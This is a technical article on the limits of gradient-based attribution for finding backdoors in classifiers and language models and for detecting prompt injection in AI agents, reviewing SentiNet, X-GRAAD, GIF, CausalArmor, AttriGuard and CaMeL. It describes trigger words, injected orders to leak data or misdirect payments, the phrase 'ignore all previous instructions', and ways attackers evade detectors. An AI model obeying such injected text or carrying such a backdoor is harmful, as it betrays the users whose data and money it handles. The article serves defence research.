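Researchers still draw similar conclusions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the gradients of robust classifiers are concentrated much closer to zero than those of other classifiers, and suggests that many pixels are "effectively ignored". That may be true, but small gradients alone don't prove it, because networks with masked gradients can also have small gradients.

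The two problems differ in what counts as a counterexample. A claim of robustness covers every change up to some size, including changes to all the pixels at once, so an attacker needs only one bad input to refute it. An explanation usually concerns a given input, and sometimes a given replacement for part of it. For the 50-year-old loan applicant, the refusal at 70 would refute a claim that the decision is robust to changes of 20 years, but not the claim that an age of 58 would change nothing.

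Robustness also usually concerns the decision rather than the score. The lender would approve this applicant's loan up to the age of 66, so the decision is robust to a 16-year increase in age, even though that increase lowers the score from 6 to 3. Similarly, an image classifier can be robust to small changes in every pixel and still depend on every pixel.

The failure rate among defences is also a poor guide to how often ordinary saliency maps contain false zeros. People who design defences keep the ones that pass their tests, and if those tests rely on gradients, a defence can pass by making the gradients uninformative. Gomes notes that training may produce such a defence despite the designers' best efforts. Nobody selects ordinary models for uninformative gradients, although the ballot networks show that very confident models can still have them.

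## Saliency in the search for backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might add the meaningless word "tq" to some of the film reviews in a classifier's training data and label those reviews negative. The classifier then judges ordinary reviews correctly but calls almost any review containing "tq" negative. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), an effective backdoor leaves the model's performance on ordinary inputs about the same and works with high probability when the trigger is present.

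A trigger that overrides the rest of the input must have a large effect on the output, so a saliency map of an input that contains the trigger may show where it is.

### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) applied this idea to images. It used Grad-CAM, which takes gradients with respect to one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels and produces a coarse heat map. It then cut out the regions that scored at least 15% of the maximum and subtracted areas that also mattered for other plausible classes.

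They then pasted each region onto clean images and counted how many the network assigned to the suspicious class. A large region can change predictions just by covering the original object, so they also pasted patches of noise in the same place and recorded the network's confidence. Across three kinds of attack, SentiNet detected 96.22% of malicious images on average and accepted 95.36% of clean ones. Guo and colleagues note that the method assumes a small trigger with recognisable edges.

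### X-GRAAD step by step

X-GRAAD does something similar for text. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, designed it for classifiers such as BERT, and it checks each text as it arrives. For each token k it computes two quantities:

Aₖ = total attention that token k receives from all positions, averaged over all heads and layers

Gₖ = length of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to token k's embedding

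It then combines them:

score of token k = (Aₖ − average A) × (Gₖ / average G)

The average A is always 1, because the attention weights at each position sum to one. Suppose "tq" receives a total attention of 4 and has a gradient five times the average. Its score is (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary adjective with a total attention of 1.5 and twice the average gradient scores (1.5 − 1) × 2 = 1.

A text's anomaly score is the highest score of any token in it. The defender computes anomaly scores for a set of clean texts and usually sets the threshold at their 95th percentile. When a new text's score exceeds the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the highest-scoring token, which might turn "tq" into "tzq", and runs the classifier again.

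Dividing by the average keeps the score the same if all the gradients shrink by the same factor. But a token with zero gradient scores zero regardless of how much attention it receives, and a token with below-average attention can't get a positive score, however large its gradient.

### Results for X-GRAAD

Das and colleagues tested three attacks on short film reviews, long film reviews and news items. They measured the attack success rate, the share of texts with a trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For BERT, X-GRAAD reduced this rate to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset, while accuracy on clean texts stayed between 90.7% and 95.2%. Retraining BERT on clean data left the success rate above 80% in every case.

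A success rate of zero is surprisingly low, because a classifier that gets 7% or 8% of ordinary reviews wrong should label some positive reviews negative even without a trigger. The altered characters may push predictions away from the attacker's class, as Das and colleagues suggest they do in another model, ALBERT.

The method still worked when the trigger was two or three words long. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5.8% for the phrase "a crimson echo" and from 83% to 2.2% for "james bond". The classifier had come to rely mainly on one word in each phrase, such as "bond", and that word got a high score.

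Results were weaker on other models. One attack on ALBERT still succeeded 20.1% of the time on short reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews was only 81.5%. ALBERT also needed a threshold at the 65th percentile, which flags about 35% of clean texts. For DeBERTa, one attack on news items still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% under an older defence that removes unlikely words. All of these tests assume that the attacker uses short, rare words.

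### Checking a suspicious token

A high score doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. The word "terrible" may have a high score in a film review too, and removing it may change the prediction. To tell them apart, a defender can remove the suspicious word from the review and add it to a hundred unrelated reviews. If adding "tq" makes the classifier label nearly all of them negative, and removing it from the original review changes that prediction, the defender has strong evidence of a backdoor. This evidence doesn't depend on the accuracy of the saliency score, which the defender used only to choose what to test.

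A clean saliency map does not suggest anything to test. It is also weak evidence that the model is safe, mainly because the trigger is usually absent from the inputs the auditor examines. SentiNet and X-GRAAD check inputs as they arrive, so the trigger is present whenever an attacker uses it. An auditor who examines a model before its release has to supply the inputs, and normally doesn't know the trigger.

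Suppose the backdoor adds 10 × ReLU(t − 0.5) to the "negative" logit, where t is 1 if the review contains the trigger and close to 0 otherwise. On reviews without the trigger, the ReLU outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so the saliency map is the same as it would be without the backdoor. This is like the age penalty in the loan model, except that an attacker chose when the backdoor applies and had a reason to choose inputs that nobody will test.

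An audit may rarely come across a backdoor's trigger. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

The sampling tested the idea behind Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that looks for poisoned training examples a model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

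*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describe how a trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its style, rather than of any single token. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that most existing defences either work only for particular types of trigger or need a clean model for comparison.

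Some newer detectors handle more varied triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one on a language model that misbehaves when a biography in the prompt describes the user as a software engineer. The detector separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the test set contained triggered prompts, so the result shows how well the detector works during an attack and is little evidence of how well it would work in an audit where the trigger never appears.

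### High attribution without control

A high attribution score can also mislead researchers looking for the parts of a model that carry out a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor. A fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes these models continue an English prompt in French or German.

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on others, then tested whether those features controlled the model's behaviour. They set the features to zero on triggered prompts (ablation) and added a feature to prompts without the trigger (steering).

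The table shows the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The three results in each row can come from different autoencoders. Detection is an F1 score, which is 1 when a feature perfectly separates triggered prompts from the others.

| Source of the features | Detection | French text after steering | Drop in French text after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
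| Attention output | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| Feed-forward output | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| Sum of all outputs so far | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points |

Features from all three places could detect the trigger, but only those in the running sum gave much control over the language. Even with those features, suppressing a behaviour was sometimes easier than causing it. For the German trigger, ablation lowered the share of German text by 92 percentage points, but steering never produced any German text.

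Antoun and colleagues also computed a gradient attribution for each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of a logit difference. This difference was the summed logits of tokens that begin the expected French continuations minus the summed logits of six common English words. The product estimates the effect of removing the feature, as in attribution patching. They ranked the features for each of 50 triggered prompts.

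Three features in the last layer met the criterion for a possible link to the trigger. Two of them were among the 20 highest attributions on 92% of the prompts, and the third was on 68%. Yet steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three raised the share of French text on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%, although it should have fallen if the features controlled the backdoor.

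Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has largely made by the last layer. The gradients may still be accurate, because they measure the effect on the next token's logits, while the ablation and steering tests measured the language of up to 64 generated tokens. A feature can make French words somewhat more likely without determining the language of the whole text. Antoun and colleagues therefore use attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside ablation and steering.

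Antoun and colleagues also simulated an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, training autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some of the features could switch the model's output on ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. An auditor could learn from this that the model has features for switching language, which is unsurprising in a multilingual model. They found that tracing how the trigger causes the switch still required comparisons with triggered prompts.

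### Criteria for explanations in security

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) proposes six criteria for explanation methods. It tests six methods on two Android malware detectors, a malicious PDF detector and a system that finds vulnerabilities in source code. The table gives the average results for plain gradients and integrated gradients.

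| Criterion | What a good method does | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing its top features quickly lowers the predicted class's score (lower is better) | 0.600 | 0.431 |
| Descriptive sparsity | It scores most features near zero, so an analyst has few to inspect (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.886 |
| Completeness | It gives a usable explanation for every input | Yes | Yes |
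| Stability | It gives the same top features each time (1 is best) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Efficiency | It does not delay the analyst | 0.005 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction | Weak | Weak |

SHAP failed the completeness criterion on a harmless Android app, where it gave every feature a score of zero. This criterion differs from the property of integrated gradients that is also called completeness. SHAP removes features at random, and harmless apps have many features that suggest they are safe, so removing some of them often doesn't change the classification.

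Plain gradients did almost as well as integrated gradients at finding important features in the PDF detector and one of the malware detectors, but much worse in the other two systems. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output score back to the input features layer by layer.

A method could miss an influential feature and still do well on most of these criteria. Descriptive accuracy tests only the top-ranked features. Sparsity favors scores near zero whether or not they are correct, and a false zero can be stable. The criteria are better suited to an analyst who wants a short list of features to investigate than to one who wants to rule features out.

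Such lists can be useful. Explanations of the PDF detector showed that it relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript.

They rated none of the six methods robust, but they thought the known attacks on explanations would be hard to adapt to security data such as program code. Researchers have since published many more attacks. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. Some of the attacks change the input, while others change the training data or the model. Some backdoors have a trigger that changes the prediction but leaves the explanation looking normal, so even the saliency map of a triggered input may not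 reveal the trigger.

Baniecki and Biecek describe defences such as combining several explanation methods and training models to have more stable explanations. They report that researchers disagree about whether it is better to fix the explanation methods or the models. Combining methods helps when an attacker has targeted only one of them, but an attack can target several. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues showed in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) that developers can train a model so that a feature it still uses has low saliency under six explanation methods at once.

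An auditor can't rely on saliency scores alone, even when several methods agree, if the model's maker has a motive to hide something, as would a lender accused of age discrimination or a supplier who may have planted a backdoor. The auditor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the scores, such as whether the lender's model gives different outputs when the auditor changes the applicants' ages.

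### How much a clean map should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows that clean saliency maps may be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The rates in this example are assumed for illustration. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor and computes saliency maps for a batch of inputs. If there is a backdoor, the chance that the batch contains the trigger is 2%. When the trigger is present, the maps reveal it 90% of the time. When the trigger is absent, the maps flag some harmless token 5% of the time.

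If the model has a backdoor, the chance of clean maps is

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.933

If it has no backdoor, the chance is 0.95. The probability of a backdoor after clean maps is therefore

(0.10 × 0.933) / (0.10 × 0.933 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.098

The clean maps have lowered the auditor's estimate from 10% to 9.8%. Better saliency maps would hardly help, because even if they always revealed any trigger in the batch, the estimate would still be about 9.8%. A batch certain to contain the trigger would help much more, because clean maps would then lower the estimate to about 1.2%.

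If the maps flag a token, the estimated probability of a backdoor rises only to 13%, because most flags are false alarms. But the auditor can add the token to a hundred unrelated inputs and see whether the predictions change. Assume a real trigger always passes this test and a harmless token passes it one time in a thousand. If the flagged token passes, the probability of a backdoor rises to about 98%.

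These figures also assume that nobody has tried to hide the trigger from the maps. If the maker has trained the model so that the maps flag a batch containing the trigger only 5% of the time, the same as any other batch, clean maps are equally likely with and without a backdoor. Clean maps then leave the auditor's estimate at 10%, however many inputs the batch contains.

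## Gradient scores as a measure of information flow in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that search the web, read a mailbox or make payments. The tools' results are added to the model's input alongside the user's request, and some of those results contain text written by strangers. Security researchers have begun to use gradients to measure how much such text influenced an agent's actions. A zero gradient for text that did have influence matters more here than on a heat map, because a system that finds no influence may allow a payment that a stranger's text caused.

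### Prompt injection

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread emails, one of which contains an order to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The model receives the request and the emails as one sequence of tokens and may obey the order, even though the attacker only sent an email.

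*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent reads an injected instruction early in a task, keeps it in its context and acts on it several steps later.

A filter can look for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", but attackers can avoid them. One message that He and colleagues tried described sending all Slack messages to an outside address as part of a company's procedure for new staff. It got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to remove injected instructions.

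### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and ignores its wording. Each value carries a label, and a value computed from several others gets all of their labels. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the labels "untrusted" and "secret", so combining an untrusted web page with a secret bank balance gives a result that is both. A policy might forbid untrusted data from determining a payment, or secret data from appearing in an email.

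Labels are easy to track through a line of code that adds two numbers. But in a language model, any input token may affect any output token, so the safe rule is to give every output the labels of everything the model has read. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a restaurant's opening hours and email them to a friend. The restaurant's website is untrusted, so the whole conversation becomes untrusted once the agent has read it, and the policy blocks a harmless email, a problem researchers call overtainting.

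CaMeL, a leading defence, reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. It uses two separate models. One plans the task and writes code without seeing untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but can only return values. According to Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes. In the main tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 58% for the undefended agent, and the average time per task rose from 11 to 165 seconds.

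Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, in which an agent can read untrusted text in a temporary copy of its conversation to keep that text out of the main one. They proved in Lean that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's checks turned off. The proof covers the program around the model. For the model itself, LLMbda still uses the safe rule, which gives each conversation the labels of all the messages sent in it.

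Label tracking can also produce false zeros. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Similarly, a ReLU can have a zero gradient even when its being off affects the output.

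### How GIF measures flow

In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to avoid overtainting by measuring how much each part of the input influences each output. In their main example, an agent screens job applicants under rules that require five years of experience. An applicant with two years of experience hides an instruction in their CV telling the agent to recommend hiring them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. For this recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected text, 27 to the system prompt with the hiring rules and 16 to the rest of the context.

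To define flow, they choose a span (a run of consecutive tokens) and add random noise U to its embeddings, leaving all other tokens unchanged. Each coordinate of U has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ. The model then samples the next token, Y, from its output probabilities. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much observing Y reduces uncertainty about U. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of U.

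Computing this quantity exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF instead uses a linear approximation at the actual prompt. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of the model's final hidden state with respect to the span's embeddings, and let W be the matrix that maps this state to logits. A small change u in the embeddings changes the logits by about WJu.

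The effect of this change on the probabilities p depends on the softmax Fisher matrix:

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the diagonal entries of F are 0.09 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.09. Each row sums to zero, which is correct because raising both logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

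Combining the two steps gives a matrix that describes the effect of changes in the embeddings on the output distribution:

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

For small u, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, a standard measure of how easily one can tell them apart, is about ½ uᵀMu. Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that has the same ½ uᵀMu but adds Gaussian noise to its output. The mutual information of that channel has an exact formula, which they use as the GIF score and call the capacity:

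capacity = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ × [sum over i of log(1 + τλᵢ)]

The eigenvalues λᵢ of M give the sensitivity of the output in different directions. Their sum, the trace of M, is the span's influence. The capacity is at most τ/2 times the influence, and the two quantities are almost equal when τ is small.

The influence is closely related to gradient saliency. Expanding F gives

trace of M = sum over tokens j of pⱼ × ‖∇ log pⱼ‖²

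where the gradient is with respect to the span's embeddings. The influence is therefore the average squared length of the gradient of a token's log probability, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero only if the gradient is zero for every possible next token. This avoids the false zeros that can come from differentiating a single logit.

### The local soundness theorem

Štorek and colleagues prove that

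I(U; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ), as τ goes to 0

where o(τ) stands for an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ shrinks. The theorem assumes that, within some distance of the prompt, the linear approximation of the hidden state is off by at most a constant times the squared size of the change.

The proof starts with the flow written as the average divergence between each noisy output distribution and the mean of those distributions. Replacing that mean with the original distribution p can only increase the result. For small noise, this larger quantity is τ/2 times the influence, plus o(τ). Finally, replacing τ/2 times the influence with the capacity changes the bound by at most τ²/4 times the squared influence.

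Lean has checked the whole argument, so the theorem holds under its assumptions. Štorek and colleagues note that this check does not verify any deployed model. A bound for a particular amount of noise would also require the constant in the assumption and the distance over which the assumption holds, much as the Taylor bound requires a limit on curvature.

Computing M exactly for a large model would take thousands of backward passes per output token, so the system estimates the influence by multiplying M by a few random vectors, with a method called Hutch++. On 150 output tokens, the ranking of input tokens from a single random vector had a correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking, and 64 vectors raised this to 0.988. The scores themselves were less accurate, with an error of 63% of the size of the exact scores for one vector and 36% for 64. The estimates are therefore better suited to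 ranking tokens than to measuring influence in bits.

### A model with two possible tokens

In a corollary about these estimates, Štorek and colleagues exclude spans with zero influence as "the trivial no-flow case". For such a span, the theorem shows only that I(U; Y) ≤ o(τ), which allows some flow even when the noise is small. Suppose one token's logit exceeds another's by 10x², and x = 0. The slope there is zero, so the score is zero for every τ. But noise with a variance of 0.01 produces a flow of about 0.004 bits, because moving x in either direction makes the first token more likely.

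The score can miss far more when the input changes by a larger amount. Consider a model with two possible tokens, "yes" and "no", and a one-number input x that is either 1 or −1. The logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by z = 10x, so the probability p of "yes" is the sigmoid of 10x. At x = 1:

p(1 − p) ≈ 0.000045

M = 10² × p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0045

capacity at τ = 0.01 = ½ log₂(1 + 0.01 × 0.0045) ≈ 0.00003 bits

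The score is the same at x = −1. But if the two values of x are equally likely, the output provides 0.999 bits of information about which one the model received, since the output is almost always "yes" for 1 and "no" for −1. The score understates this difference by a factor of about 30,000.

This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns small noise around x = 1. With a variance of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so −1 is 20 standard deviations away. The actual flow from the noise is about 0.00005 bits, which is still more than the score of 0.00003. With a variance of 1, the actual flow is about 0.5 bits and the score is 0.003. Both underestimates are consistent with the theorem, because it bounds the flow only in the limit of small τ.

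An attacker can replace whole tokens, not just add small noise. The user wants to know whether changing "pay account A" to "pay account B" would change the payment. The more decisively the text determines the answer, the closer p is to 0 or 1 and the smaller the score. At x = 0, where both answers are equally likely, the same function has a score of 0.16 bits, about 5,000 times as high as at x = 1.

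### Ranking the spans

GIF's users can fairly reply to this example that the system ranks the input tokens by their influence on one output token, rather than comparing the raw score with a fixed threshold. All spans share the same F for that output, so the model's confidence affects them all in much the same way. If z = 10x + 2y, the influence is 100p(1 − p) for x and 4p(1 − p) for y. The influence of x is 25 times that of y at any level of confidence, so x ranks first.

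This also holds approximately for a full vocabulary. When one token has almost all the probability, F is roughly proportional to the probability left for the other tokens, provided their relative shares stay the same. Growing confidence then shrinks every span's score at a given output position by the same factor, but that factor differs between positions. A system that added up scores over a whole tool call would therefore give little weight to the tokens about which the model was most confident.

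Ranking does not help when the flat part of the network affects some spans and not others. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and two web pages each contain an order to send the money to the attacker's account. Let y be 1 if the request is present, let a and b be 1 if each page is present, and let the logit difference between paying the attacker and not doing so be

z = 10y − 20 × ReLU(1 − a − b)

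With the user's request and both pages present, z is 10 and the agent almost certainly pays the attacker. Both pages score zero because the ReLU is off, while the request scores 0.0045. The request therefore ranks above both pages, but removing both pages would lower z to −10 and stop the payment. GIF perturbs one span while holding the others fixed, so it can miss influence that two sources share. In this case, perturbing both pages together would also miss it unless the noise were large enough to switch on the ReLU.

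### Benchmarks and baselines

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open-weight models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections against agents that use tools, and AgentDAM tests whether web-browsing agents leak private information. For each action, they measured the share of the highest-ranked tokens that belonged to the injected or private text, then checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent broke the policy.

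The table shows the average AUROC over the six models, using the top 5 and the top 50 tokens. AUROC is the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AgentDojo, top 5 / 50 | MSB, top 5 / 50 | AgentDAM, top 5 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Gradient of one logit | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
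| Attention (RTBAS) | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.57 |

Both gradient methods did much better than attention on average, although attention did best with Gemma 4 on AgentDojo. GIF did only slightly better than the gradient of the output token's logit, so most of its success seems to come from ordinary gradients. The additional theory makes the score easier to interpret but barely improves the ranking.

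GIF also did better on average than GPT-5.5, which the researchers asked to identify the influential tokens in a sample of runs. GIF had an average AUROC of 0.87 at an average cost of $16, compared with 0.78 and $148 for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 did better than GIF with Gemma 4.

Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall, meaning that GIF flags almost all violations, even before a second model reviews the flagged text. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a system can reach high recall by flagging many harmless runs. An AUROC of 0.75 on AgentDAM means that the scores of violations and harmless runs overlap considerably, so near-perfect recall there would probably come with many false alarms.

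A review by a second model can remove some of these. The system highlights the one to three spans with the highest scores and asks a language model whether to allow the action. On various measures of accuracy, the model scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high with this method as it did when shown the whole run. With one highlighted span, the method used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB, but only about 20% to 25% fewer on AgentDAM, because the runs there contained less irrelevant text.

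The scores can come from a different model than the agent's own. Using Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse the actions of GPT OSS 120B, a model 200 times as large, changed no measure of accuracy on AgentDojo by more than 0.9 percentage points. This reduces the computation GIF needs and allows its use with models whose internals are closed. But the theorem then applies to the small model, so if the large model had a backdoor that the small one lacked, a zero score would be no evidence about the trigger's influence on the large model.

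### Cases that the benchmarks leave untested

These results are good evidence that text with a high score is worth checking, but much weaker evidence that text with a score near zero had no effect. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks do not label which tokens caused each action, and they use the locations of the injected and private text instead. Testing whether low-scoring text had an effect would require replacing low-scoring spans, alone and in groups, and seeing whether the actions changed.

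In one example from Štorek and colleagues, an agent turns a user's private notes into a Reddit comment that mentions a neighbour's name but not the user's home address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while attention gives it 9%. Štorek and colleagues present the zero score as a certificate of zero flow. But the address could still have influenced the comment's wording, for example by prompting the agent to leave out details about the neighbourhood. Rerunning the agent with other addresses would test this. If the comment's probability stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that the address had no influence.

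The benchmark's labels can also make GIF look worse than it is. In one AgentDojo run, an agent emailed the attacker's address without the content the attacker wanted. The benchmark counted this as a failed attack, but GIF traced 31% of the flow into the address to the injected text.

Štorek and colleagues do not report separate results for attacks that repeat an instruction in several places. They also do not test GIF against attackers who know about it and write text to get a low score. Such an attacker might lower the score of each copy by repeating an instruction until the model is certain to obey, as in the example with the two web pages.

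Like other gradient methods, GIF treats the tokens already generated as fixed, including the agent's reasoning. Suppose an agent reads an injected account number on a web page, writes "I will pay account B", and then copies the number from that sentence into a payment. The sentence may get most of the score and the page little, although the number came from the page. An auditor would have to trace the flow back through each step.

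Gradient scores computed only from the start of the output can also miss an attack. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied images with tiny alterations that make a model follow an attacker's instructions. If the model would begin its answer with "I" with or without the attack, the gradient of that first token's probability does not single out the parts of the image that cause the harmful words later. They instead used the gradient of the length of the model's final hidden state and removed the parts of the image with the highest scores, which reduced the success of the attacks to nearly zero.

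### Removing text and rerunning the model

Some defences measure finite effects directly. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and each untrusted tool result in turn and measure the effect on the action Y that the agent proposes:

effect of X = [log P(Y with everything present) − log P(Y without X)] / number of tokens in Y

CausalArmor makes this check only before actions that could do harm, such as sending a message or a payment. If a tool result has a larger effect than the user's request, a language model removes any instructions from that result. The system then deletes the agent's later reasoning and has the agent choose its action again. Because many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities, a smaller model with 12 billion parameters computes the effects in a single batch.

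In the two-token example, this test would find the influence that GIF misses. If removing the input changes x from 1 to −1, the log probability of "yes" falls by 10.

AttriGuard, the defence of He and colleagues, tests whether the agent would propose the same action if the untrusted text were less able to command it. A language model rewrites every tool result, turning code-like structures into ordinary sentences and orders into descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. The agent then chooses its next action again, with its own earlier actions unchanged. AttriGuard allows the original tool call if the new one matches it and blocks it otherwise. When the two calls differ only in their details, another language model decides whether they match.

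The table gives results on AgentDojo for attacks disguised as an important message from the user. The times for CausalArmor come from harmless tasks and those for AttriGuard from tasks under attack, so the two sets of times are not directly comparable.

| Defence and agent | Successful attacks, without and with defence | Harmless tasks completed, without and with defence | Time relative to no defence |
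|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.3 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.2 |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | 2.8 |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% | 2.9 |

Both defences stopped nearly all of these attacks, with far less delay and far fewer lost tasks than CaMeL. They also held up fairly well against attackers who adapt. On another benchmark, where the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. In a test by He and colleagues, attackers had full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. With Gemini, the same attackers beat PromptArmor in 29.5% of cases and MELON,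 another defence that reruns the agent, in 82%.

### Redundant sources

CausalArmor removes one source at a time, so it can miss redundant ones. In the example with the two web pages, removing either page alone leaves z at 10, so each page's measured effect is zero. Removing the user's request lowers z to 0, which reduces the log probability of the payment by 0.69. Because the request has the largest measured effect, CausalArmor would let the payment through. Removing both pages together would lower the log probability by 10 and expose the attack.

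The comparison with the user's request gives some protection. If the attacker wants an action unrelated to the request, removing the request should hardly lower the action's probability. Even a small effect from one copy of the injected order can then be enough for CausalArmor to flag it. The danger is greatest when the attacker changes a detail of something the user asked for, such as the account that receives a payment.

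Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence so thinly across tool results that none stands out. They argue that this is hard in ordinary language because one passage usually has to contain the decisive instruction. They found this pattern in AgentDojo's multi-turn attacks. They suggest testing groups of sources in future work.

AttriGuard weakens commands in all the tool results together, so two copies of a command cannot hide each other in this way. But it is meant to preserve facts. If both pages stated that the attacker's account was the right one for the bill, the rewritten pages would probably still contain the account number, and the agent would propose the same payment. He et al. exclude cases where the user lets untrusted text fully determine a detail that the attacker wants to control.

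The successful attacks on AttriGuard all tried to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attackers stopped ordering the visit and wrote only that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a helpful step in the user's task. Allowing the attackers 500 attempts instead of 200 did not increase their success against Gemini.

The agent's reasoning can also act as a redundant copy of an injected order. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that read a landlord's notice demanding a bank transfer before it would show the full document. They removed the demand from the notice but left the reasoning in which the agent had accepted it, and the agent still sent the money. When CausalArmor ran without the step that deletes such reasoning, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. But CausalArmor deletes reasoning only after it flags a tool result.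 If the reasoning already contains the order, removing the tool result may have little effect, so CausalArmor's test may never flag it. AttriGuard also keeps the agent's earlier reasoning when it reruns the model, so an order that the agent has already adopted could survive the rewriting, although He and colleagues found no successful attack that worked this way.
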